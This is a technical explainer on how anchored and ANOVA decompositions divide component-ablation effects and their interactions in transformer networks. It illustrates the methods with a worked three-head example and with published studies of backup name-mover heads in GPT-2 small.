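# Anchored and ANOVA decompositions of component ablation effects

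## What an ablation experiment measures, and why effects do not add up

The anchored decomposition and the ANOVA decomposition are two ways to divide up the effects of switching off parts of a neural network. Each assigns one term to every part, one to every pair of parts, and so on up to the whole set. Researchers want the terms for pairs and larger sets, called interactions, because the effects of removing parts separately often don't add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, removing either of two parts alone may have no visible effect, while removing both makes the network fail. An anchored decomposition measures every effect from one fixed state of the network, such as the one with every part switched on. An ANOVA decomposition, named after the statistical analysis of variance, averages over many states. The two can give interactions of different sizes, and even opposite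 signs, from the same experiment.

### Components, ablation and the output measure

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Later layers take this sum as input, and the final prediction depends on it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use "component" for anything that adds its output to this stream, from a whole attention layer down to a single neuron. For ablation, a component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately,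 including a group of heads.

Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with zero, an average, the activation from a different input, or a learned constant. The rest of the network then runs as usual, but every later component receives an altered residual stream, so its output may change too. The measured effect of an ablation therefore includes both the removal of the component's original output and all the downstream changes this causes.

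The experimenter also needs a number to measure. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the difference is d, the right answer is e^d times as probable as the wrong one. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a difference of 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1.

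Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures, mainly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. Probability is less suited to adding up effects, because the same addition of 2 logits may move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, starting from even odds. Their effects on the logit difference add exactly. But the first head raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88%, and the second only from 88% to 98%, so the heads seem to overlap even though nothing in the network makes them overlap. The choice of measure also changes which components get noticed. On a task where GPT-2 small has to predict a year later than a given one, *Towards Best Practices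 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists five important heads by logit difference and only three of those five by probability.

### The heads that took over

The best-known case of effects that do not add up comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, in this example "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

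Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a subset of components that together carry out a task. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that information to three name-mover heads, which turns their attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

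When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the model's name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. (Using zeros as the replacement value, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of 0.28 from 2.57 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.) Other heads, which had written little of the answer before the ablation, now wrote it. Wang and colleagues named the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation backup name movers, though only four of the eight closely resemble the originals in what they attend to and copy.

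They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. But dropout is not necessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, and in their examples a later attention layer increased its contribution to partly make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of 70% for the share of the lost contribution that is restored, in which case an ablation would measure only 30% of a component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found compensation for many of the heads, but the amount varied widely between heads and from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

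Compensation does not require a dedicated backup either. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to this step. Components also interact when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reverses what the layer before it wrote, and reverses more when the earlier layer wrote more. Ablating the earlier layer in such a model therefore also removes part of the correction. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup name movers.

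Single ablations can badly mispredict the effect of ablating several components together. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers on sorting and reversing sequences and found a group of early components whose joint ablation did 14 times the damage that their individual results predicted. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, focusing on heads that favour prior knowledge over the content of the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed the answer on a set of examples, and for 85.5% of those examples no single ablation was enough. This percentage does not by itself show that the effects are non-additive, because a changed answer is an all-or-nothing measure. Single ablations did shift the underlying logit margin, by 0.2 to 1.7, and 21 perfectly additive contributions could produce the same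 pattern if it takes several of them to cross the threshold.

Single ablations are usually read on the assumption that removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) state in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, say that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. As a quick check, they suggest ablating a set of components together and comparing the result with the sum of the single effects. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists, but a match is weaker evidence that there is none, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

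### The run table

A three-component example is enough to show the whole difficulty. Heads A and B each turn a signal from an upstream head C into the answer. C is like an S-Inhibition head in the IOI circuit, A is like a name mover, and B is like A's backup. The numbers are invented and kept small.

The run table v(S) gives the output measure, say the average logit difference, when exactly the components in S are left intact and the others under study are ablated. Each component is either intact or ablated, so three components need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs:

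| | neither A nor B intact | only A | only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C ablated** | v(none) = 0 | v(A) = 0 | v(B) = 0 | v(AB) = 1 |
| **C intact** | v(C) = 0 | v(AC) = 3 | v(BC) = 3 | v(ABC) = 3 |

All other components of the network stay intact in all eight runs.

The intact network has v(ABC) = 3. Removing A alone leaves v(BC) = 3, and removing B alone leaves v(AC) = 3, so neither removal lowers v. Removing both leaves v(C) = 0, a drop of 3. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would dismiss both A and B, although the network needs at least one of them to produce any answer. Removing C lowers v by 2 rather than 3, because A and B together still produce a weak answer without the signal, v(AB) = 1, which neither produces alone.

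The table records only outputs, so at least two mechanisms could produce it. B may be inactive until A is ablated, as with the IOI backups, or A and B may both write the answer all the time while the output cannot rise above 3. Distinguishing these requires looking inside the network, for instance by measuring how much B writes to the residual stream before and after A is ablated.

### Interaction contrast, redundancy and synergy

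The interaction contrast measures how far two effects are from adding up. It is the change in one component's effect when another goes from ablated to intact. For A and B, with the remaining components held in some state T:

contrast of A and B = [v(T, A, B) − v(T, B)] − [v(T, A) − v(T)]

The first bracket is what A adds when B is intact, and the second is what A adds when B is ablated. Swapping A and B doesn't change the contrast, so it is a property of the pair. The contrast is zero if the effects of A and B add.

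A negative contrast in v means the components are redundant. They can stand in for each other, so each adds less when the other is present. A positive contrast means synergy, where the components contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extreme cases as logic gates. In an OR gate either input is enough, so ablating one of them from the working state does not change the output. In an AND gate both inputs are necessary, so ablating either one breaks the output. Heads A and C form an AND gate when B is ablated, with a contrast of 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3.

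So are A and B redundant? The run table gives two answers:

- with C intact, the A–B contrast is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = **−3**
- with C ablated, the A–B contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = **+1**

Both are correct. When the signal from C arrives, either A or B is enough to produce an answer, but without that signal both are needed. A single number for the interaction between A and B has to come from one of these lines or from a weighted mixture of them. An anchored decomposition uses one line, and an ANOVA decomposition uses a mixture whose weights depend on how often C is intact.

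We compute contrasts for larger sets of components by taking repeated differences. The three-way contrast is the A–B contrast with C intact minus the A–B contrast with C ablated, which is −3 − 1 = −4. Starting from another pair gives the same result. The A–C contrast is −1 with B intact and +3 with B ablated, and −1 − 3 = −4. A three-way contrast of zero would mean that A and B interact the same way whether C is intact or ablated.

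Ablation effects that depend on the state of other components are easy to find in real networks. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) revisited IOI in GPT-2 small, treating the 26 circuit heads as one component and the remaining 118 heads as another. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so the 118 heads support the correct name only when the circuit is intact. The contrast between the two groups is 1.44 + 1.08 = +2.52, a synergy about two thirds as large as the 3.68 effect of ablating all 144 heads.

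### The sign reverses when results count damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report this interaction as −2.52. Both numbers are correct, because theirs is calculated from damage, the drop from the intact model. They subtract the sum of the separate damages from the joint damage, which always gives the contrast in v with its sign reversed. In the running example, with C intact, losing both A and B causes damage of 3 and losing either alone causes none, so the interaction is +3 in damage and −3 in v.

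The names for interactions cause more confusion than their signs. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, subtracts the sum of separate ablation effects from the joint effect and calls a negative result redundancy, on the grounds that the effects overlap. Its clearest case is the model AlphaMed-8B, where ablating certain attention heads and parts of the MLPs together had an effect 1.806 smaller than the sum, a shortfall of about 24%. By this rule, heads A and C are redundant when B is ablated, because removing A, removing C and removing both each have an effect of 3, so the joint effect is 3 less than the sum. But neither head can do anything without the other. Their effects overlap because removing either one is enough to lose the answer. The same rule classes A and B as "coupled", although they are perfect substitutes.

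An unqualified interaction contrast is therefore best read as a contrast in performance, v, where a negative value means that the components can replace each other. When reading a published figure, it helps to check whether it measures performance or damage and which sign denotes redundancy.

### Two choices behind every reported interaction

An experimenter first chooses the value that replaces an ablated component. Switching from zeros to averages can change every entry in the run table except v(ABC), and so can change every contrast.

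The state of the other components is a separate choice that determines which entries of a finished table go into a contrast and how they are weighted. Two researchers can therefore study the same network with the same replacement values, get the same results in all eight runs, and still report −3 and +1 for the same pair of heads.

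## Computing the anchored decomposition from ablation runs

An anchored decomposition requires one fixed state of all the components under study, called the reference state or anchor. In the running example, the A–B contrast is −3 when the anchor has every component intact and +1 when it has every component ablated.

### The formula

Give every component two states, a target and an anchor. To find the term for a set U, run the network once for every subset W of U, with the components in W at their targets and all other components at the anchor. Then combine the outputs f with alternating signs:

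term(U) = sum over all subsets W of U of (−1)^(|U| − |W|) × f(W at target, the rest at the anchor)

Here |U| is the number of components in U. An output counts positively if W lacks an even number of U's components and negatively if it lacks an odd number. For small sets, writing f(A) for the output with only A at its target, the formula gives:

- empty set: f(anchor)
- A: f(A) − f(anchor)
- A and B: f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(anchor)

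The last line is the interaction contrast of A and B with every other component at the anchor.

An equivalent recursive form is often easier to understand. The term for U is the output with all of U at target and the rest at the anchor, minus the terms of all smaller subsets of U, including the empty set. Each term is therefore the part of that output that the smaller subsets' terms leave unexplained, and the terms of U and all its smaller subsets add up exactly to the measured output.

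A term is zero whenever any of its own components is at the anchor. If A's target equals its anchor, moving A to its target changes nothing, so each output in the sum with A in W equals the output for the same W without A. These two outputs have opposite signs in the sum, so they cancel. A state in which only A and C differ from the anchor therefore needs only four terms: the constant, A, C and AC.

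Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, trace this decomposition back at least to Sobol' (1969). Chemists call it cut-HDMR (high dimensional model representation), after work by Aliş and Rabitz in 2001. The "cuts" are the lines, planes and higher-dimensional slices through the anchor along which one evaluates the function. The decomposition requires only that the function have a value at every mixture of target and anchor states, and a neural network produces an output for any such mixture. As Mase and colleagues point out, it needs no probability distribution and no assumption that the inputs are independent.

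In an ablation experiment, the states in the formula are intact and ablated, and an intact component's activation can still change when others are ablated. If an experimenter instead froze head B at its original activation, B could not compensate for the loss of A, and the measured interaction might be different.

### Dividends and Möbius inversion

With the ablated state as anchor and the intact state as target, f(W at target, the rest at the anchor) is the run-table entry v(W). The anchored terms are then the Harsanyi dividends from game theory. A cooperative game assigns a value v(S) to every group of players S, and the Harsanyi dividend of a group is what it adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (Riday, Shajalal and Stevens, 2026) defines the dividends as the only numbers such that, for every S, the dividends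 of S and all its smaller subgroups sum to v(S).

Only one set of numbers can do this, because one can solve the equations in order of set size. The equation for a single player contains one unknown, its own dividend. The equation for a pair adds one more unknown, and so on up to the full set. The alternating sum above is the Möbius inversion formula, which solves all the equations at once. Game theorists usually set v(none) = 0, but a network rarely outputs exactly zero when the studied components are ablated, so the decomposition must keep v(none) as the term for the empty set.

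We can turn the run table into a table of dividends without writing out the alternating sums, by making one pass for each component in turn. Each pass changes only the entries whose sets contain that component, subtracting from each one the current entry for the same set without it. In the example, the entry for ABC starts at 3. The pass for A subtracts the BC entry, 3, and leaves 0. The pass for B subtracts the current AC entry, also 3, and leaves −3. The pass for C subtracts the current AB entry, 1, and leaves −4, which is the three-way contrast.

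### The same eight runs from two ends

The same procedure gives the decomposition anchored at the intact network if each run is labeled by the components it removes rather than those it keeps. For example, the run v(BC) becomes "A removed".

| Set | Ablated reference: change when components are switched on | Intact reference: change when components are removed |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting output) | 0 | 3 |
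| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
| AB | +1 | −3 |
| AC | +3 | −1 |
| BC | +3 | −1 |
| ABC | −4 | +4 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **0** |

With the ablated reference, the terms measure what the heads add to a disabled model. No head has any effect by itself. Adding C together with either A or B brings the output to 3, and the −4 term corrects for counting that gain twice and for the small AB term. The intact reference instead measures the effect of removing heads from a working model. Here the AB term of −3 is the entire drop in output from removing both A and B.

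Both columns account for the same difference of 3 between the fully ablated and fully intact networks, but they divide it differently. The A–B term changes sign because C is ablated in one reference and intact in the other. The A–C and B–C terms also change sign. Only the term for the full set keeps its size, because there are no other components to hold fixed.

Its sign flips because removing a component reverses the direction of a difference. A removal term therefore equals the contrast in v for sets of even size and the negative of that contrast for sets of odd size. Pair terms have the same sign in both conventions, so −3 still means redundancy. If results measure damage instead of output, every term in the right-hand column changes sign again.

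Most published interactions between components are measured from the intact model, because ablation experiments usually start there. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures the interaction between an attention head and an MLP in each of three circuits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It subtracts the separate effects of ablating the head and the MLP from the effect of setting both to zero. All three interactions were too large to neglect, and the paper found no rule that predicts their signs.

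### Finding backup heads by ablating twice

Single ablations of an intact model cannot always find a backup head. In the example, B's first-order term from the intact reference is zero, as it would be for a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same effect when ablated alone, and the same derivative of the output with respect to their activation. No score based on those three measurements can distinguish them, although ablating the primary component does.

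Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. It then ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. In the terms used here, it compares first-order effects from two anchors. The paper's second proposition says exactly what the comparison contains. Let I(T) be the interaction of a set T anchored at the intact model and counted in damage, with I(u) simply the damage from ablating u alone. If S is the removed set and u the candidate, then

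effect of u after removing S = sum over all subsets R of S of I(R together with u)

The effect of u after removing S is the damage from ablating S and u together minus the damage from ablating S alone. Each damage is a sum of interactions, and those without u appear in both sums and cancel. This leaves u's original effect plus every interaction, of any order, between u and members of S.

In the running example, removing B after A is gone does damage of 3, which is B's original effect of 0 plus the A–B interaction of +3. Removing B after both A and C are gone does no damage, since the output is already 0. B still has interactions of +3 with A, +1 with C and −4 with A and C together, but they add up to zero. A zero change therefore doesn't prove that a candidate has no interactions with the removed set.

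Gong and colleagues rank heads using the logits of all 50,257 tokens, not only the logit difference. For each prompt, they compute the variance of the change in these logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A head's score is the average of this variance after the primary heads are removed minus the average before. The score measures how much the size of the head's effect grows, so a high score does not by itself show that the head now supports the right answer.

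The main test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. Removing them reduced the 2.57 margin between the two names by only 0.28, and removing the eight documented backups alone reduced it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects (0.67). Treating each group as one component gives an intact-anchored interaction in v of −(1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30) = −0.72, a strong redundancy. Random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

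The next test was to find the eight backups among the 141 other heads. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head (guessing gives 0.5). The best single-ablation or gradient-based score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal. Still, only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups.

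Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would have exposed the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the output and depth in the network. On new prompts from two collections, removing these sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of about 0.40, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 for the real name movers. This is good evidence that the interactions are specific to the name movers. Adding unrelated heads to the primary set also gradually lowered the AUC, to 0.74 with four added.

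The documented labels favour conditional co-ablation somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by what changed after they ablated the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five dormant heads using only measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation recovered these with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation. Ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers is much simpler, requires no ablation, and did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.93 on the original labels and 0.955 on the new ones. These backups can therefore be found without ablating twice. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which covers scores computed from one head at a time.

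Correlation alone cannot show that one head compensates for another, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact run, which kept those heads from responding. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread. The documented eight accounted for slightly less than half of the rise in direct contributions to the margin after the removal. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17 in total.

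Outside this circuit the advantage is less clear. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the score agreed only weakly with how much each head compensated, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and then the ten other heads that each method ranked highest. The heads picked by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models, on average 6.7 times as much, but those picked by a gradient-based score from the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much.

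### A map that uses neither end

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, mapped synergy and redundancy between heads of the IOI circuit. They chose ten heads covering five roles and ran all 1,024 combinations of ablated and intact heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. The other 134 heads stayed intact.

Their single-head scores use the ablated reference, so each score is the improvement in the logit difference when one head is switched on and the other nine remain ablated. The four S-Inhibition heads each add between 0.22 and 0.47, while two of the three name movers slightly lower the logit difference. These two name movers resemble A in the running example, which adds nothing when it is the only head switched on.

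The pair map has no single reference. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues define synergy as the largest positive contrast over all 256 states of the other eight heads, and redundancy as the size of the largest negative one. The map shows synergy minus redundancy. In the running example, the runs contain two contrasts for A and B, 1 and −3, so the pair would have a synergy of 1, a redundancy of 3 and a map value of −2, which matches neither contrast. A map value near zero can therefore mean that two heads never interact, or that they interact strongly in opposite directions depending on the states of the other heads.

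Reporting both extremes is more informative than reporting their difference. An induction head paired with a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token, has a redundancy of 0.226 and a synergy of 0.000. By the paper's definition, this means their contrast is never noticeably positive, whichever other heads are intact, so the choice between an intact and an ablated reference could change the size of the interaction but not make it a synergy. Pairs of a duplicate-token head and an S-Inhibition head show the reverse, with an average synergy of 0.266 and a redundancy of 0.000. Pairs of name movers have a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165, so the reference may determine the sign of their interaction.

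The individual numbers may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself in two places. The four pairs of an induction head and an S-Inhibition head have the highest average synergy, 0.383, and almost no redundancy. But the appendix lists one of these pairs as the strongest synergy on the whole map, at only 0.193, which cannot be right if the four average about 0.38. The paper also describes pairs within the same role as mostly redundant, but its own averages for name movers and for S-Inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy.

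With an ablated reference, adding components to a study can change every term already computed, because it changes what "everything ablated" means. In a second analysis, the reference ablated 26 heads instead of ten. The single-head score of head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and that of name mover 9.9 fell from −0.052 to −0.525. Terms from the intact reference don't have this problem, because components outside a term's own set stay intact whether or not they are in the study. A report that uses an ablated reference should therefore list all the components it ablates.

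### How many runs it takes

A term of order k requires 2^k runs, one for each subset of its k components, so a pair takes four runs and a triple takes eight. The full decomposition of n components takes 2^n runs, and the same runs can be used to compute every term from every possible anchor. The ten-head study by Aghilar and colleagues took about 21 minutes on one CPU for five sets of prompts. At the same speed, running all 67 million combinations of 26 heads would take about six months for each set of prompts.

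Low-order terms share most of their runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, computing all single and pair terms from one anchor takes 10,441 runs: one for the anchor, 144 with one head changed and 10,296 with two. Triples would add 487,344 more. High-order terms are also noisier, since each combines more measurements.

Stopping at pairs gives exact outputs only for states in which at most two components differ from the anchor. In the running example, the constant, single and pair terms from the ablated reference predict an output of 7 for the intact network, which produces 3. The corresponding terms from the intact reference predict −4 for the fully ablated network, which produces 0. The missing three-way terms, −4 and +4 respectively, account for these errors.

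When the question is about a group, measuring the group directly takes many fewer runs. Conditional co-ablation scored all 141 candidates in 283 runs beyond the intact one, and each score reflects interactions of every order with the three name movers. A version that added up only the pair interactions needed 567 runs and reached an AUC of 0.927, so in this circuit the higher orders added little to the ranking. The interaction of −0.72 between the name movers and their backups came from four runs. It is the sum of 1,785 terms, one for every set that contains at least one head from each group, and the four runs do not show how much each term contributes.

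## Computing the ANOVA decomposition over a background distribution

An anchored decomposition gives −3 or +1 for the interaction between heads A and B, depending on the reference state. The ANOVA decomposition instead averages over the states of C and any other component outside the pair, weighted by a background distribution, which is a probability distribution over the states the components can take. The experimenter still has to choose this distribution, and the choice can change the interaction.

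### The formula

Suppose the background distribution sets each component's state independently of the others. Give every component a target state, as in the anchored case. The ANOVA term for a set U is

term(U) = sum over all subsets W of U of (−1)^(|U| − |W|) × average of f(W at target, the rest drawn at random)

This is the anchored formula with one change. Components outside W take random states instead of anchor states, and the formula uses the average output over those random draws. For small sets it gives:

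- empty set: the overall average output
- A: the average with A at its target, minus the overall average
- A and B: the average with both at target, minus the average with A at target, minus the average with B at target, plus the overall average

The terms for all the sets add up exactly to the output at the target state. Owen (2018), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, credits Hoeffding (1948) and Sobol' (1969) with introducing the decomposition independently. Owen also notes that it works for any function of independent inputs, as long as the function's square has a finite average.

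An anchored term is zero whenever one of its own components is at the anchor. An ANOVA term instead averages to zero over the states of any one of its components, with the others held fixed. For example, the AB term averages to zero over the states of A when B is fixed. Averaging turns "A at target" into "A drawn at random", and the outputs for those two cases enter the sum with opposite signs, so they cancel.

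Any two different terms are therefore uncorrelated, or orthogonal. For example, if we hold A and C fixed and average over B, the AC term stays constant and the AB term averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. The same argument works for any pair of terms, because two different sets always differ in at least one component. It requires the components' states to be independent, because if B tended to be intact whenever C was, fixing C would change the distribution of B.

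The variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so the variance of the output over the background splits into one nonnegative part per set, called a variance component.

### The running example at p = 1/2

The simplest background leaves each component intact with probability p = 1/2, where p is called the keep probability. All eight runs in the run table are then equally likely, so the decomposition needs no new measurements.

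For each set of components, we first average the outputs of the runs in which that set is intact. For A, the four outputs are 0, 1, 3 and 3, which average 1.75. We then apply the Möbius passes from the anchored decomposition to these averages instead of the raw run table, which gives the ANOVA terms for the intact network.

| Set | Average output with this set intact | ANOVA term in the intact network | Average effect or contrast | Share of variance |
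|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 1.25 | – | – |
| A | 1.75 | +0.5 | +1 | 12.9% |
| B | 1.75 | +0.5 | +1 | 12.9% |
| C | 2.25 | +1 | +2 | 51.6% |
| AB | 2 | −0.25 | −1 | 3.2% |
| AC | 3 | +0.25 | +1 | 3.2% |
| BC | 3 | +0.25 | +1 | 3.2% |
| ABC | 3 | −0.5 | −4 | 12.9% |

The terms add up to 3, the output of the intact network. Each term is smaller than the average contrast beside it because it measures a step from the average rather than from the ablated state. The output averages 1.75 with A intact and 0.75 with A ablated, so switching A on adds 1 on average, but the intact state is only 0.5 above the overall average of 1.25. Each additional component in a set S contributes another factor of 1/2, so the term for S equals its average contrast divided by 2^|S|.

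These numbers are also the coefficients of a polynomial. If a, b and c are +1 for an intact component and −1 for an ablated one, then for all eight states

v = 1.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c − 0.25ab + 0.25ac + 0.25bc − 0.5abc

Mathematicians call this the Walsh or Fourier expansion of v. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that the constant is the mean and that the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance. Here the variance is 1.9375. Single effects account for 77.4% of it, pairs for 9.7% and the triple for 12.9%.

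Some software encodes intact components as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient for a set of odd size. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention, under which the coefficient for A would be −0.5 even though A raises the output.

### What averaging reveals and what it hides

Heads A and B each have an average effect of 1, but neither has an effect of its own when measured from either of the two usual anchors, everything ablated or everything intact. Switching A on adds 0 when B and C are both ablated, 1 when only B is intact, 3 when only C is intact, and 0 when both are intact. The two zeros occur in the backgrounds that correspond to the anchors. C adds 0 when A and B are both ablated, 3 when exactly one of them is intact, and 2 when both are, for an average of 2 over the four backgrounds.

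Averaging can also hide an effect. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Switching on either input adds 1 if the other is off and subtracts 1 if the other is on. At p = 1/2, both average effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Like an anchored effect of zero, an average effect of zero therefore does not prove that a component is idle.

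The average A–B contrast of −1 has a similar weakness, since it is halfway between −3 and +1 and no state of the network produces it. It correctly suggests that A and B are more redundant than synergistic over this background, but the ABC contrast of −4 is needed to show that the relationship reverses when C is ablated. The ABC contrast is the same as in the anchored decomposition from the ablated reference, because no other components are left to average over.

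A large contrast can account for little variance. The ABC contrast is twice the size of C's average effect but explains only a quarter as much variance, because we divide the contrast by 8 and the average effect by 2 before squaring.

The variance can't be split among anchored terms in the same way. With the ablated state as the reference, the example has three pair terms and one triple term, with values of 1, 3, 3 and −4 when all the components involved are intact. Over the same eight states, their variances are 0.19, 1.69, 1.69 and 1.75. These add up to 5.31, more than the actual variance of 1.94, because the terms are correlated and partly cancel. Any percentage computed from them would depend on how one divided the cancellation among the terms. The anchored single terms are all zero, even though an additive description explains 77.4% of the variance.

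Owen describes a one-number summary, the mean dimension, which is the average size of the sets, weighted by their variance components. It is 1 for a purely additive function and 1.35 in the running example. It is also very close to 1 for some complicated functions, such as a model of mortgage securities that Owen cites, in which additive effects accounted for about 99.96% of the variance.

### Factorial designs and resample ablation

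The running example is a factorial design, an experiment that tries every combination of a few settings. One fixed replacement value defines each component's ablated setting.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from another input. The experimenter records each component's activations on a collection of prompts, then inserts randomly chosen recordings when running the network on the prompt under study. To make the background distribution independent, the experimenter must draw the prompts for A and B separately. Each component has one possible state for each prompt in the collection.

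The formula is the same for both backgrounds. *Satisfiability of Ordering CSPs Above Average* (2015) calls the general decomposition the Efron–Stein decomposition and describes it as an extension of the ±1 expansion to any set of independent random inputs. A factorial design is the special case in which each input takes two values.

A component with more than two possible values has no single average effect, because there is no single pair of states to compare. Its term has a separate value for each activation, and the term for a pair of components is a table. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) computes such tables for the input features of networks trained on tabular data. It divides each feature into bins, fits single and pair effects by least squares, and then shifts the entries so that every row and column of a pair table sums to zero. It summarizes the table by its root mean square,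 which is the square root of the variance component if all cells are equally likely. The same calculation would work for a head with three settings, such as intact, zeroed and replaced by its mean.

The choice between the two backgrounds matters for heads like A. At p = 1/2, C is intact in half of the runs, so A can have an effect in those runs. Under resampling, every component outside W carries information from some other prompt. If we measure the terms at the prompt's own intact state, the averages in the formula are the entries of a run table in which "ablated" means "resampled, averaged over draws". The ANOVA terms are then the dividends of that table, anchored at the ablated reference. If resampled activations were as useless as ablated ones in the running example, A and B would again score zero.

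### The generalized Wick decomposition

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) develops a version of the ANOVA decomposition for interpretability research that also allows dependent inputs. It splits the output on a particular input into an overall average, a contribution from each component and a contribution from each combination of components. The name comes from the Wick product, which does this for products of random variables, whereas the paper's version works for arbitrary functions, such as neural networks.

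For a function of two variables, the interaction term at the values x and y is

f(x, y) − average of f(x, Y) − average of f(X, y) + 2 × (average with X and Y drawn separately) − (average with X and Y drawn together)

Capital letters stand for random draws. "Drawn together" means X and Y come from the same input, which preserves any correlation between them. If X and Y are independent, the last two averages are equal, and the formula reduces to the ANOVA pair term.

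The product f(x, y) = xy is the simplest example. Suppose x = 3 and y = 5, while X averages 1 and Y averages 2. If X and Y are independent, the output of 15 splits into four parts:

- overall average: 1 × 2 = 2
- x alone: (3 − 1) × 2 = 4
- y alone: 1 × (5 − 2) = 3
- interaction: (3 − 1) × (5 − 2) = 6

The interaction is large because both values are well above average. If X and Y have a covariance of 1, the average product rises to 3 and the interaction falls to 5. Because the two variables now tend to be high together, part of the joint excess is expected.

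Over the background distribution, this interaction term always averages to zero, so its average cannot measure how strongly two components interact. MacLeod and colleagues define a separate quantity for the average case, the generalized covariance:

K = (average output with X and Y drawn together) − (average output with X and Y drawn separately)

When the output is the product of two activations, K is their ordinary covariance. For a network, K measures how much the average output depends on whether the two activations come from the same input. A researcher can estimate it by resampling both components from one other prompt, then resampling each from a separate prompt, and comparing the average outputs.

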